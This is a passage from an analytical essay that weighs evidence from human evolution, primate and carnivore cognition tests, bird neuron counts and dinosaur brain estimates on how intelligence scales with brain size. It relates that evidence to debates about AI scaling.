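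Yudkowsky did draw one positive conclusion from the growth of our ancestors' brains, that better algorithms must have made each extra bit of brain more valuable for evolutionary fitness. An animal has limited energy to divide among its organs. If a little more energy would do more for survival and reproduction in the brain than in the immune system, natural selection shifts energy to the brain until the two returns are about equal. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were nearly worthless, or extra neurons added hardly any thinking, the brain would shrink and the saved energy would go elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

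The argument depends on both how much better an animal thinks with a larger brain and how many more descendants it has because it thinks better. Brain growth shows that the combined effect was worth the energy, but we can't infer either return separately from it. Depending on how many more mates it won, a small improvement in thinking could have spread and a large one could have failed to. Yudkowsky wrote that we can learn "very little quantitatively" from the record about larger brains with constant algorithms. In *New report*, which announced the paper, he repeated that brain growth is not direct evidence of an intelligence scaling factor.

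Even the conclusion about fitness depends on whether the energy supply changed. If cooking made energy easier to obtain, brains could have grown without any improvement in algorithms, because the benefit of an extra neuron would more easily have outweighed the burden of feeding it. Yudkowsky assumes the supply was fixed, but Herculano-Houzel's account gives a specific reason to think it wasn't.

He also used the record to answer people who argue that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware. He replied that the path from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, to modern humans did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size, even with improved algorithms. That is true, and it counts against a rule under which every noticeable gain requires ten or a hundred times more hardware. But it doesn't rule out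 logarithmic curves in general, because a steep enough one gives any desired gain from a fourfold increase, as the table above illustrates.

### Selection for technology, and culture

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has debated the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky, objects to the comparison for a different reason. Evolution favoured whatever helped chimpanzees leave descendants, which for most of their history had little to do with inventing or passing on tools. At some point selection on our own ancestors changed, and abilities that had barely mattered began to help them reproduce. Large gains can come quickly after a change of target, because easy improvements are still available.

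On this view the chimpanzee point is too low on the graph. Humans should be compared with an animal that has a chimpanzee-sized brain and a long history of selection for the abilities on the vertical axis, but no such animal is available. Suppose one would score 4 on the scale where a chimpanzee scores 1 and a human 10. Brain size then accounts for a 2.5-fold gain, and the exponent for brain mass falls from 1.7 to 0.7. Christiano's point matters for AI because developers select their programs for useful abilities from the start, so they shouldn't expect a sudden jump from starting to select for those abilities.

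The cultural intelligence hypothesis goes further by specifying which abilities changed. Under this hypothesis, people are much better than chimpanzees at learning from one another, especially through language, but not vastly better at reasoning in general. Learning from others lets each generation start from what earlier ones worked out. A person who solves an equation, for example, uses methods that took many people centuries to develop.

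Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested the idea by giving apes and small children the same problems. Chimpanzees did about as well as the children on problems that involved physical objects, but the children were far ahead on those that depended on other individuals, such as learning a solution by imitation. If general intelligence rose steeply with brain size, the children should have led on both kinds, since even a small child has a much larger brain than a chimpanzee.

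The experiment also shows a weakness in any single value of A. A curve fitted to the physical problems would be almost flat, while one fitted to the social problems would climb. Neither would show how adults compare, because small children have had little time to learn, and older children go on to solve physical problems that no chimpanzee can. Supporters of the hypothesis expect this, since older children have absorbed more from other people, but a larger brain that takes longer to mature would produce the same pattern. The social tests may also favor children, because the experimenters in such studies are usually human and the ape has to learn from another species.

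Yudkowsky took the cultural argument seriously. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and people can share what they know, so the Moon landing overstates the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain. The more of the achievement we credit to population size and writing, the less we can credit to larger brains and better algorithms. But these causes also depend on one another, because language multiplies what individuals can work out, and an individual needs a certain kind of brain to use language. Yudkowsky doubted that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if a device let them transfer skills from brain to brain.

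The disagreement then turns to whether the gain from culture could happen again. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, a system above the human level can't gain by crossing it again. Yudkowsky replied that people may have only just crossed it, because they share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while AI systems might copy whole skills from one to another. A defender of the threshold can answer that the first step, from no accumulation to some, brought most of the benefit. Yudkowsky admitted that growth records can hardly confirm or refute such claims. A comparison of two species certainly can't, since the human point lies above the chimpanzee's whether culture brought a single gain or the first of many.

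### The fossil series

Fossils offer some points between the two species. The skulls of hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, show roughly how large their brains were. Herculano-Houzel's chapter predicts their neuron counts from skull capacity and the primate rule. Applying the rule in reverse to those counts, with 93 billion neurons for a 1,500-gram brain, gives the approximate brain masses in the table.

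| Group | Predicted neurons | Approximate brain mass |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 billion | 400–530 g |
| *Homo rudolfensis* to *Homo antecessor* | 50–60 billion | 780–940 g |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion | 980 g |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 billion | 1,210–1,450 g |
| Modern humans | 86 billion (counted) | 1,500 g |

The two columns are the same measurements in different units. Nobody can count neurons in a fossil, so the table would not show whether an extinct species packed its neurons more tightly or loosely than other primates. The series spans less than a factor of four in mass, and it adds points between the chimpanzee and the human but hardly extends the range. The points are also not independent, because these species are close relatives and some are probably ancestors of others.

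The vertical axis, intelligence, is even harder to measure. No one can give a test to *Homo erectus*, so researchers use stone tools, traces of fire and other remains as proxies. Tools got more elaborate as brains got larger, which would fit with larger brains making better toolmakers, but later hominins also inherited more knowledge from earlier ones. Date is therefore a confounder, as release date is for AI models, because brain size and accumulated technique both increased over time. Better tools may even have led to larger brains by providing the food needed to sustain them.

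Our own species shows that technology is a poor proxy for intelligence. People with brains of modern size lived for many thousands of years before anyone farmed, wrote or smelted metal. Their descendants went from stone tools to spacecraft while brain volume hardly changed. A difference in tools between two earlier species is therefore weak evidence that their individuals differed in intelligence, and even weaker evidence of how much.

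Neanderthals are a natural test of whether brain volume alone explains intelligence, because their brains were about as large as ours and may have been larger. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that they reached a high brain size relative to their bodies by a different evolutionary path, which makes them closer to an independent case than most of the fossil series. If they were less intelligent than modern humans, something other than volume made the difference. If they were equally intelligent, we still couldn't tell how steeply intelligence rises with brain size, because the two species' brains were about the same size. Yudkowsky inferred only that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent human evolution. He acknowledged that this could mean either that larger brains no longer added much intelligence or that greater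 intelligence no longer led to more descendants.

Small-brained species that survived into the time of larger-brained ones are more useful, because they let us separate the effect of brain size from that of date. *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* are the best-known candidates, but researchers dispute what each could do. If either made tools or organised its life much as larger-brained hominins did, a small brain with a suitable design was enough for those activities, and the simple account in which brain volume drives ability becomes much less plausible. If other species left the archaeological remains that researchers have attributed to these two, they add little evidence, because a lack of elaborate tools could reflect a small population or lost materials as easily as low intelligence.

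Yudkowsky used the fossil record to estimate how much intelligence a given amount of natural selection added. He put about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. He argued that if intelligence had become much harder to improve as it rose, the second step should have taken far longer than the first. He admitted that these species are just named points in the fossil record, and that nobody has measured how much intelligence each step added. Selection on brains may also have grown stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns.

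He used population genetics to limit that possibility. A new mutation that raises its carrier's fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. With 10,000 individuals and an advantage of 1%, the probability is 2% and the time is about 1,800 generations. With an advantage of 0.1%, the probability falls to 0.2% and the time rises to about 18,000 generations. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate us from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, so if the advantage from each mutation had become tiny, brain evolution would almost have stopped.

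The calculation gives a minimum for the fitness gain from each mutation, but the gain in intelligence could still have been small. Yudkowsky gave the example of sexual selection, in which being slightly cleverer might win many more mates. The argument also relates intelligence to the amount of selection instead of brain size, and selection changed the brain's size and design together. Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't show how much more intelligent *Homo erectus* would have been with a larger brain and the same wiring.

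## Cognitive tests across primates and other mammals

Comparing many species avoids some of the weaknesses of comparing only chimpanzees and people. If ability rises with brain size across dozens of species, a peculiarity of one species is less likely to explain the result. Researchers can also check whether some other property of the brain predicts ability better than size does. But they need a test that animals as different as lemurs and elephants can take, so most have used short tasks with food rewards.

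### Three large comparisons

In 2007, Robert Deaner, a psychologist at Grand Valley State University in Michigan, and his colleagues compared several measures of the brain with existing estimates of general ability for each primate genus (a group of closely related species). An earlier analysis had produced these estimates by combining primates' relative rankings in many published experiments. Overall brain size predicted ability, and correcting it for body size may be a mistake, according to the press report *Bigger is smarter* (2007). Deaner cautioned, in an account from the university, that the team had data on too few species to be conclusive.

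MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolution of Self-Control*, gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, including 23 primate species as well as other mammals and birds. Both tasks require an animal to resist an obvious but wrong movement. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food in container A three times. The experimenter then puts food in A again, moves it to container B while the animal watches, and lets the animal search. In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food from the end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and for ten trials the animal must still go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and bumping into the wall.

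Brain volume explained 43% to 60% of the variation between species on the cylinder task and on a composite of both tasks. Among primates alone, it explained 55% to 68%. These percentages are r² values, which measure how closely the species follow a fitted line. They don't give the line's slope, so a high r² is compatible with either a large or a small advantage for bigger brains.

The A-not-B scores were imprecise because each animal had a single test trial and the average species contributed about 13 animals. If half the members of a species would pass, the pass rate in a sample of 13 would typically differ from 50% by about 14 percentage points.

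Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) tested 140 zoo animals from 39 species of carnivore. Scientific American's *Animals with Big Brains Are Better at Problem Solving* reports that each animal had 30 minutes to get food from a box by sliding a bolt. About a third succeeded, bears most often. University of Michigan's *Brain power in animals* reports that species with larger brains relative to their bodies did better, while manual dexterity, effort and social group size did not predict success.

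The primate studies favoured absolute brain size, while the carnivore study favoured relative brain size. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a comparison of neuron counts in carnivores, points out that species with larger absolute brains also tended to do better at the puzzle box, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

### Rival measures of the brain

Researchers correct for body size because a larger body needs more nervous tissue to run it. The best-known correction is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which Harry Jerison proposed in 1973:

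EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^0.667)

Both masses are in grams, and an EQ of 1 means that an animal has the brain mass expected for a mammal of its weight. Another common correction is the residual, the difference between a species' actual brain volume and the volume predicted by a line fitted to the species in the study. Researchers who count cortical neurons usually don't correct for body size. They assume that ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, regardless of the rest of the brain.

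The table compares three of these measures, using round figures for body mass.

| Species | Body mass | Brain mass | EQ | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65 kg | 1,500 g | 7.7 | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 45 kg | 400 g | 2.6 | 7.4 billion |
| African elephant | 5,000 kg | 4,600 g | 1.3 | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 6,760 kg | 2,700 g | 0.6 | 3.2 billion |

Of the four species, the elephant has the heaviest brain and the chimpanzee the lightest. Encephalization quotient (EQ) and the number of cortical neurons both rank the four in the same order, with humans first and the whale last, so these species can't show which measure is better. Comparisons among primates can, and there EQ did badly, explaining only 17% of the variation in MacLean's composite scores. Among the other species in MacLean's data, it explained less than 1%.

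One likely reason is that the EQ formula corrects too much for body size. *A farewell to EQ* estimated how much more brain a larger body needs by comparing adult males and females in primate species where the sexes differ greatly in size. It found an exponent of about 0.27, far below Jerison's 0.667. An animal ten times as heavy as another needs a brain 4.6 times as large to get the same score with Jerison's exponent, but only 1.9 times as large with an exponent of 0.27. EQ therefore gives large animals, including the great apes, scores that are much too low.

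A researcher who tries several measures and reports only the best one will overstate how well it fits. Suppose four measures are unrelated to ability and to one another. In a study of 11 species, any one of them will typically explain about 5% of the variation by luck, and the best of the four about 21%. The real measures overlap, which reduces this inflation, but researchers can add to it when they choose which species to include, which scores to analyse and how to correct for body size. *Comparative Tests of Primate Cognition* (Deaner, Nunn and van Schaik, 2000) showed that different ways of scaling the brain produce different results. Early studies had linked primate cognition to ecological demands and later ones to social demands, and the two groups of studies had scaled brain structures differently.

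The remedy is to choose a measure and then test it on new data. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) came close to this. It used results from ManyPrimates, a collaboration that had tested 421 animals from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups, and the animal chose a cup immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds. ManyPrimates had found no relation between the scores and any of 11 features of the species' lives, such as group size and the share of fruit in the diet.

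EQ didn't predict the scores either. Brain mass predicted them weakly in the full sample, but the result narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. Some species had only one or two animals in the sample. The fit improved each time van Schaik and his co-authors removed the species with the fewest animals, and it was nearly perfect for the 11 species with at least ten animals each.

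Removing species with few tested animals could be expected to improve the fit, because an average over one or two animals is mostly noise. The slope also hardly moved, from 0.111 with all 41 species to 0.114 with 11 (in units explained below), so the choice of species didn't create the effect. I would still be wary of a near-perfect fit to 11 points, since dropping data until the fit looks perfect is normally a bad sign. The test also wasn't entirely independent, because van Schaik and Judith Burkart co-wrote the 2007 and 2014 studies too, and many of the species were the same. Even so, absolute brain size has now predicted primates' cognitive performance better than EQ three times, with different kinds of score.

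### Why related species are not independent points

A species inherits much of its brain and behaviour from its ancestors. Two closely related monkey species may both have large brains and high test scores because their common ancestor had a large brain and similar abilities. Treating them as two independent pieces of evidence would then count the same evolutionary event twice.

Take four invented species. A1 and A2 are close relatives, as are B1 and B2.

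| Species | Brain mass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 g | 42 |
| A2 | 12.6 g | 40 |
| B1 | 100 g | 72 |
| B2 | 126 g | 70 |

An ordinary regression of score on the logarithm of brain mass gives an r² of 0.97 and a p-value of about 0.01. Yet within each pair, the species with the larger brain scored lower. The apparent relation comes entirely from the difference between the A and B lineages, and any other difference between them, such as eyesight or diet, would fit the scores just as well.

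A phylogenetic regression uses the family tree to correct for this. Suppose the A and B lineages separated 10 million years ago and each pair split 1 million years ago. The four species then provide three independent comparisons: A1 with A2, B1 with B2, and the average of the A species with the average of the B species. The method gives less weight to differences that had longer to accumulate. Each comparison within a pair covers 2 million years of separate evolution, 1 million for each species, while the comparison between lineages covers about 19 million. With these weights, r² falls to 0.59 and the p-value rises to 0.23, so the evidence for a relation is no longer convincing.

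For larger trees, researchers usually use an equivalent method called phylogenetic generalised least squares. It includes a number, λ, that they estimate from the data. If λ is 0, related species resemble each other no more than unrelated ones do, and the result is an ordinary regression. If λ is 1, their resemblance is proportional to the evolutionary history they share. MacLean and colleagues used this method for the percentages given above and found that λ was significantly greater than zero in most cases.

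The method doesn't remove confounders. If larger brains and broader diets tended to evolve together, a regression on brain size alone would include any effect of diet in its estimate for brain size. MacLean and colleagues checked this for primates by including both brain volume and the number of food types a species eats. Together, these explained 80% of the variation in composite scores, and diet had the larger independent effect, with an r² of 0.59 compared with 0.28 for brain volume. A broad diet might favour the evolution of self-control, or it might supply enough energy for a large brain. Either way, the figures of 55% to 68% overstate how much of the variation can safely be attributed to brain volume.

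Body size and lifespan are harder to separate from brain size. In a 2014 study, Jeffrey Stevens compiled published results on how long animals from 13 primate species would wait for a larger reward. According to Beran's summary in *The comparative science of "self-control"* (2015), the best predictor of waiting time was a composite of body mass, absolute brain size, lifespan and home range. Larger primates waited longer, but the composite can't show whether their brains were the reason.

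### Does the relation hold outside the primates?

Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, reanalysed MacLean's data and several other datasets. They concluded that self-control, meaning giving up an immediate reward for a better outcome later, appears to be unique to anthropoids (monkeys and apes). On the A-not-B task, only anthropoids clearly beat the one-in-three success rate expected from guessing. They also cited MacLean's regressions as evidence that brain size predicts inhibition in anthropoids but not in other mammals, for which they reported p = 0.71.

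That account of the regressions is too broad. MacLean's primate analysis included lemurs, which aren't anthropoids, and the figure of 0.71 is for the A-not-B scores of all the non-primates, including birds. On the cylinder task and the composite, non-primates with larger brains did better. The A-not-B sample had only eight non-primate species after MacLean and colleagues removed the Asian elephant, which had the largest brain and the lowest score. Brain volume explained 24% of the variation among those eight, with a p-value of 0.11. Eight species are too few to establish or rule out a relation of that strength.

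Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for phylogeny, because earlier analyses had found no phylogenetic effect. MacLean's estimates of λ suggest that they should have. Their group comparison is particularly vulnerable to confounding, because monkeys and apes share a long evolutionary history and differ from other mammals in many ways besides self-control.

The data support a weaker version of their claim. Brain size predicts performance fairly well among primates, but the evidence outside primates is thin and depends on the task. Anatomy could partly explain this difference, because under the scaling rules described earlier, brain size is a better proxy for neuron count in primates than in other mammals.

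### Elephants and whales

Ranking mammals by absolute brain size alone would put elephants and whales ahead of people. Deaner acknowledged this as a puzzle and thought that some correction for body size was probably needed, though a smaller one than EQ makes. He based this on how hard it is to imagine that these animals are smarter than we are, rather than on a measurement.

The elephant in MacLean's sample scored lowest of all 27 species tested on the A-not-B task, the opposite of what absolute brain size predicts. Cortical neuron count fits this result better, because nearly all of an African elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum. It has about 45 cerebellar neurons for every cortical neuron, compared with about four in most mammals, and it has fewer cortical neurons than a chimpanzee. However, this was one species on one task, and elephants rely heavily on smell, so a test that requires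 them to watch food move between containers may underestimate their ability.

Whales also once looked like a serious problem for the neuron count. Researchers sampling brain tissue under a microscope had estimated 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale and more than 37 billion for the pilot whale, over twice the human number. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, suspected that the earlier teams had sampled too little tissue. They divided the cortex from the right half of one adult male's brain into 148 blocks and counted the neurons in each with Herculano-Houzel and Lent's method. They doubled the result to get 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate for the minke whale. The cerebellum had another 54.2 billion.

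The new count closely matches the 3.4 billion that the rule for non-primate mammals predicts for a cortex of that mass. A primate cortex of the same mass would have 35.9 billion. This is good evidence for the anatomical rule, although it comes from one animal and from a research group whose members had already predicted low counts for whales.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate that whales have about as many cortical neurons as macaques, baboons and elephants, and fewer than great apes. This count is not evidence about intelligence, because nobody has given a minke whale the tasks described here. Any ability assigned to the whale would be inferred from its neurons, so using it to support the claim that neurons predict ability would be circular. The count removes a possible counterexample to that claim but does not otherwise strengthen or weaken it.

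Paul Manger has proposed that whale brains grew large as the oceans cooled, because a bigger brain better withstands rapid heat loss in water. If he is right, brain volume in whales is a poor measure of resources for thinking, regardless of neuron count.

Bears may be a more useful test, because researchers have observed what they can do. The brown bear also has an unusual balance of neurons, with about 37 in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, and its cortex has few neurons for its size. Yet bears were the most successful family at opening Benson-Amram's puzzle box. Success may depend more on persistence or foraging habits than on cortical neurons, but a researcher who discounts the bears' result for that reason should be equally ready to discount the elephant's low score.

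### What the tasks measure

An animal can fail a task because it isn't hungry, can't see the food well, has never met a transparent object or doesn't trust the experimenter. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (Loyant, Collins and Joly, 2025) reviewed 143 papers and found that the common tests often have weak validity and reliability. The cylinder task was the most popular, appearing in 31% of the papers. Its results for birds are particularly hard to interpret, since crows do as well as great apes despite having far smaller brains, and parrots do poorly even though they are good at waiting for a larger reward.

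Beran also disputes MacLean and colleagues' use of the term "self-control". By his definition, self-control requires a choice between a reward now and a better one that takes longer or more effort to get. An animal facing a transparent tube doesn't have that choice and only has to suppress a movement that doesn't work. The results may then show that larger-brained species are better at suppressing movements, but that wouldn't establish that they are more intelligent.

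The short-term memory study had a similar problem. Larger-brained species were already ahead when there was no delay, and performance declined at about the same rate whatever the brain size. If large brains improved memory, their advantage should have grown as the delay got longer. Van Schaik and colleagues suggest that the test partly measured attention. They cite an experiment in which monkeys did much better at remembering which of nine boxes held food than at the easier version with two. With only two boxes, the monkeys apparently didn't watch closely because a guess would be right half the time. A low score on an easy task may therefore reflect a lack of interest.

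Researchers usually answer these objections by looking at many tasks together. Bad eyesight should hurt performance on only some tasks, so if the same species do well on very different tasks, a more general ability is a better explanation. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, report that most studies that looked for such a general factor within or among primate groups have found one. Scores on MacLean's two tasks correlated at 0.53 across 23 species. Primate species with higher scores also had more reports of innovation, tool use and deception in the wild, after a correction for how much researchers had studied each species.

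Dunbar and Shultz found much less agreement. Five supposed tests of inhibition split into two groups, one concerned with holding back and the other with understanding physical causes. But that analysis covered only seven species, and some of their other comparisons used four. Across four species, MacLean's two tasks appear to correlate negatively, at −0.74. With so few species, the correlation could easily have the wrong sign, so I would give more weight to the figure from 23 species.

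A correlation of 0.53 means the tasks share only about 28% of their variation. The general factor might also reflect something other than intelligence. Experimenters design most of these tasks for animals that have hands, pay attention to people and tolerate captivity, and a species with all three traits could do well across a battery. Adding more tasks of the same type wouldn't remove that bias.

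### A ranking, a slope or a curve?

These studies support a rough ranking of primates by brain size. Species with larger brains tend to do better, and absolute size predicts performance better than EQ does. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of chimpanzees with people, because the brains of living non-human primates range from about 2 grams to about 500 (2.4 orders of magnitude) and the relation holds after correcting for shared ancestry. Across mammals in general, the ranking is unreliable, and the elephant is one exception.

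The short-term memory data also give a slope. For the 11 best-sampled species, with brain mass in grams, the fitted line is

proportion correct = 0.137 + 0.114 × ln(brain mass)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying brain mass by ten adds 2.3 to the logarithm and so adds 26 percentage points to the score, with a 95% interval of 17 to 35. This is a measured slope, but it is the slope for finding food under cups. A harder or easier version of the test would give a different one, and so would a version that held the animals' attention better. Converting it into a slope for intelligence would require a reason to think that each percentage point represents the same amount of ability, and there isn't one.

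The data provide even less evidence about the functional form. The equation is logarithmic because van Schaik and colleagues used the logarithm of brain mass in their regression, and they didn't compare it with other forms. A power law with an exponent of 0.2 gives the same scores as their line for brains of 8 grams (about 37%) and 400 grams (about 82%). At 100 grams, the power law gives 62% and the logarithm gives 66%, a difference that would be hard to detect with 11 species.

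Neither equation can be extended far beyond the apes. The logarithmic line reaches 100% correct at a brain mass of about 1.9 kilograms, a little heavier than a human brain. For a brain ten times as heavy as ours, it predicts 123% correct and the power law predicts 170%. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the true curve must level off before that size, even if intelligence keeps rising steeply.

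## Birds and Tyrannosaurus: neuron counts and the extension of a fitted line

Crows and parrots solve some problems as well as apes do, with brains a small fraction of the size. On a plot of intelligence against brain volume, these birds lie far above any line that fits the primates. In response, some researchers have replaced volume with the number of neurons, and one of them has extended a line based on neuron counts to dinosaurs.

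### Crows on the cylinder task

MacLean and colleagues tested 36 species, but only seven were birds, and none were from the genus *Corvus*, which includes crows and ravens. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the same cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). The table shows these birds' scores alongside some from MacLean's study. A score is the share of trials in which the animal went straight to an open end of the transparent tube.

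| Species | Brain volume | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 97% |
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 cm³ | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 cm³ | 80% |
| Western scrub jay | 2.9 cm³ | 77% |

A gorilla's brain has 94 times the volume of a jackdaw's, yet the jackdaws did slightly better on the task. Ravens and chimpanzees both got every trial right, so the task was too easy to show whether they are equally intelligent, and a harder one might put the chimpanzees far ahead. But a later study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, reports a match across a wider range of abilities.

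When Kabadayi and colleagues combined their three bird species with MacLean's seven, they found that species with larger brains still scored higher, and that absolute brain volume predicted scores better than volume relative to body size. In *Bird brains*, a commentary on the study, Chappell (2016) concluded that brain size influences performance within a group of related species but can't explain the differences between groups.

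Even the relation within birds may partly reflect experience. Four of MacLean's species (the zebra finch, two sparrows and a parrot) improved significantly over their ten trials, which suggests they were still learning about transparent surfaces. All of the crows, ravens and jackdaws had encountered such surfaces before, and showed no improvement. If the smaller-brained birds were also less experienced, the slope of the fitted line is too steep.

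### Changing the horizontal axis

Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that the number of neurons might explain the match between crows and apes better than brain volume did, but they had no counts for birds. Two months later, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues published counts for 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). Songbirds (the group that includes crows) and parrots had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. For example, a macaw, a large parrot with a brain the size of a walnut, has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque monkey, whose brain is the size of a lemon (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’*, 2016).

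The usual explanation is that extra weight makes flying much harder, so natural selection favoured small, tightly packed neurons. Birds also keep a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex, than mammals do. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, songbirds 0.98, and mammals 0.26.

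The next table compares neuron density in two parrots and two monkeys. The figures come from *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The chimpanzee figures are repeated from earlier.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey parrot | 8.8 g | 1.6 billion | 180 million |
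| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 20.7 g | 3.1 billion | 150 million |
| Squirrel monkey | 30.2 g | 3.2 billion | 110 million |
| Owl monkey | 15.7 g | 1.5 billion | 100 million |
| Chimpanzee | 400 g | 28 billion (predicted) | 70 million |

Plotting the number of neurons on the horizontal axis moves parrots and crows to the right, towards monkeys with much larger brains, which shrinks the anomaly but doesn't remove it. A chimpanzee's cortex has about 7.4 billion neurons, more than twice as many as the macaw's entire brain. A rook, which belongs to the same genus as the raven, has 1.5 billion in its entire brain, about a fifth as many as the chimpanzee's cortex. If ravens do match chimpanzees, either a raven's neuron must contribute more to intelligence than a chimpanzee's, or something besides the number of neurons must matter.

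As in the mammal studies, researchers can choose from many measures of the brain, and one of them may make a few outlying species fit the trend by luck. The species that prompted the change of measure therefore can't also be used to test the new one.

The suggestion came before the bird counts, which is a point in its favour. But the new counts confirmed only that crows and parrots have many neurons. We still don't know whether neuron count predicts test scores in species that weren't used to choose it as the measure. A proper test would be to fit one line to birds and mammals together, count the neurons of some untested species, write down their expected scores, and only then give them the tasks. Pairs of birds with equally heavy brains but different neuron counts would be especially useful, since brain size predicts that they'll score the same and neuron count predicts that they won't.

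The closest thing to such a test is a study by Daniel Sol and colleagues of how often wild birds try new foods or new ways of feeding. *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, a review, reports that these innovations were more common in species with more neurons in the pallium, and also in species with larger brains, in both absolute and relative terms. The result therefore supports neuron count as a predictor but doesn't rule out brain size. Because the study covered only birds, it doesn't show whether birds and primates with the same number of neurons are equally capable.

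### Two birds and two monkeys

AI Impacts tried to test whether primate brain design or neuron count matters more by comparing two monkeys with two birds. The squirrel monkey and the macaw each have just over 3 billion neurons, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot each have about half as many. Both monkeys should outrank both birds if the primate design is much better, while the squirrel monkey and the macaw should rank highest if neuron count matters most.

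No common set of laboratory tests existed for the four animals, so the researchers collected published reports of the animals' behaviour in the wild and wrote a summary for each, hiding where they could whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. Raters then judged how cognitively complex the behaviour was, and how much each category of behaviour revealed about intelligence. According to the survey's summary, there were 83 raters, which matches the 77 online workers in the main analysis plus the six people, including Paul Christiano, who answered a longer pilot version.

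The table gives the differences between average ratings in the main survey. A positive number means that the first animal of the pair scored higher.

| Behaviour | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus macaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +3.7 | +3.6 | +0.1 |
| Navigation and shelter | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Social life | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Care of young | not measured | −0.4 | +0.1 |

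AI Impacts concluded that the two animals with more neurons showed more intelligent behaviour overall, and that neither birds nor monkeys had a general advantage. It called this weak support for the view that birds and primates with similar neuron counts have similar abilities.

The larger brains' advantage comes entirely from tool use. In the other categories, no difference between the larger and smaller member of each group was statistically significant, and some favoured the smaller. A few good field observations of either owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools could have removed most of the effect. The researchers found no reports of this in the wild and scored both as having no tool use, although grey parrots do use tools in captivity. Both animals also avoid unfamiliar objects more than the other two do.

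The survey's 77 raters can show that people agree about the four descriptions, but a comparison of neuron counts still has only four data points. Those four animals have only two different neuron counts, one twice the other. The parrots and mammals were also matched on neurons in the whole brain, and a parrot typically has a much larger share of its neurons in the forebrain than a mammal does. If forebrain neurons are what matter, the parrots had an advantage but were not rated higher.

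The researchers defended using untrained judges by citing studies of people. Strangers watched a short video of someone reading a script, and their ratings correlated at 0.38 with that person's IQ score. It is unclear whether this carries over to macaws. AI Impacts acknowledged that its method was unvalidated and proposed testing it on species whose ranking is better known, such as humans and chimpanzees.

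### From a skull cavity to a mind

If neuron count predicted ability across birds and mammals, it might also predict the abilities of extinct animals. Herculano-Houzel tried this for theropods, the mostly meat-eating group of dinosaurs that includes *Tyrannosaurus rex* and the ancestors of birds, in *Theropod dinosaurs had primate-like numbers of telencephalic neurons* (2022; published in a journal in January 2023). She concluded that *T. rex* had about as many neurons as a baboon in its telencephalon, the largest part of the forebrain, which contains the cortex or pallium. Discover Magazine (2024) puts that number at over 3 billion. She also concluded that *T. rex* was probably long-lived and capable of flexible thinking.

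She had to estimate the brain's mass from the volume of the skull cavity, and then the number of neurons from that mass, before she could draw a conclusion about behaviour. Each estimate required an assumption because nobody has seen the animal's soft tissue.

Estimating brain size from the skull cavity depends on how much of the cavity the brain filled. In many reptiles, other tissue and fluid take up most of the space. The brain fills about 30% of the cavity in the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand, 31% to 42% in crocodilians, and up to 100% in modern birds. According to Sciworthy, a science news site, the fossil studies that Herculano-Houzel used assumed that theropod brains filled the cavity completely, and she acknowledged that this might make her estimates too high. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, in *How smart was T. rex?* (2024), based their estimate on crocodilians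 instead, which gives a much smaller brain.

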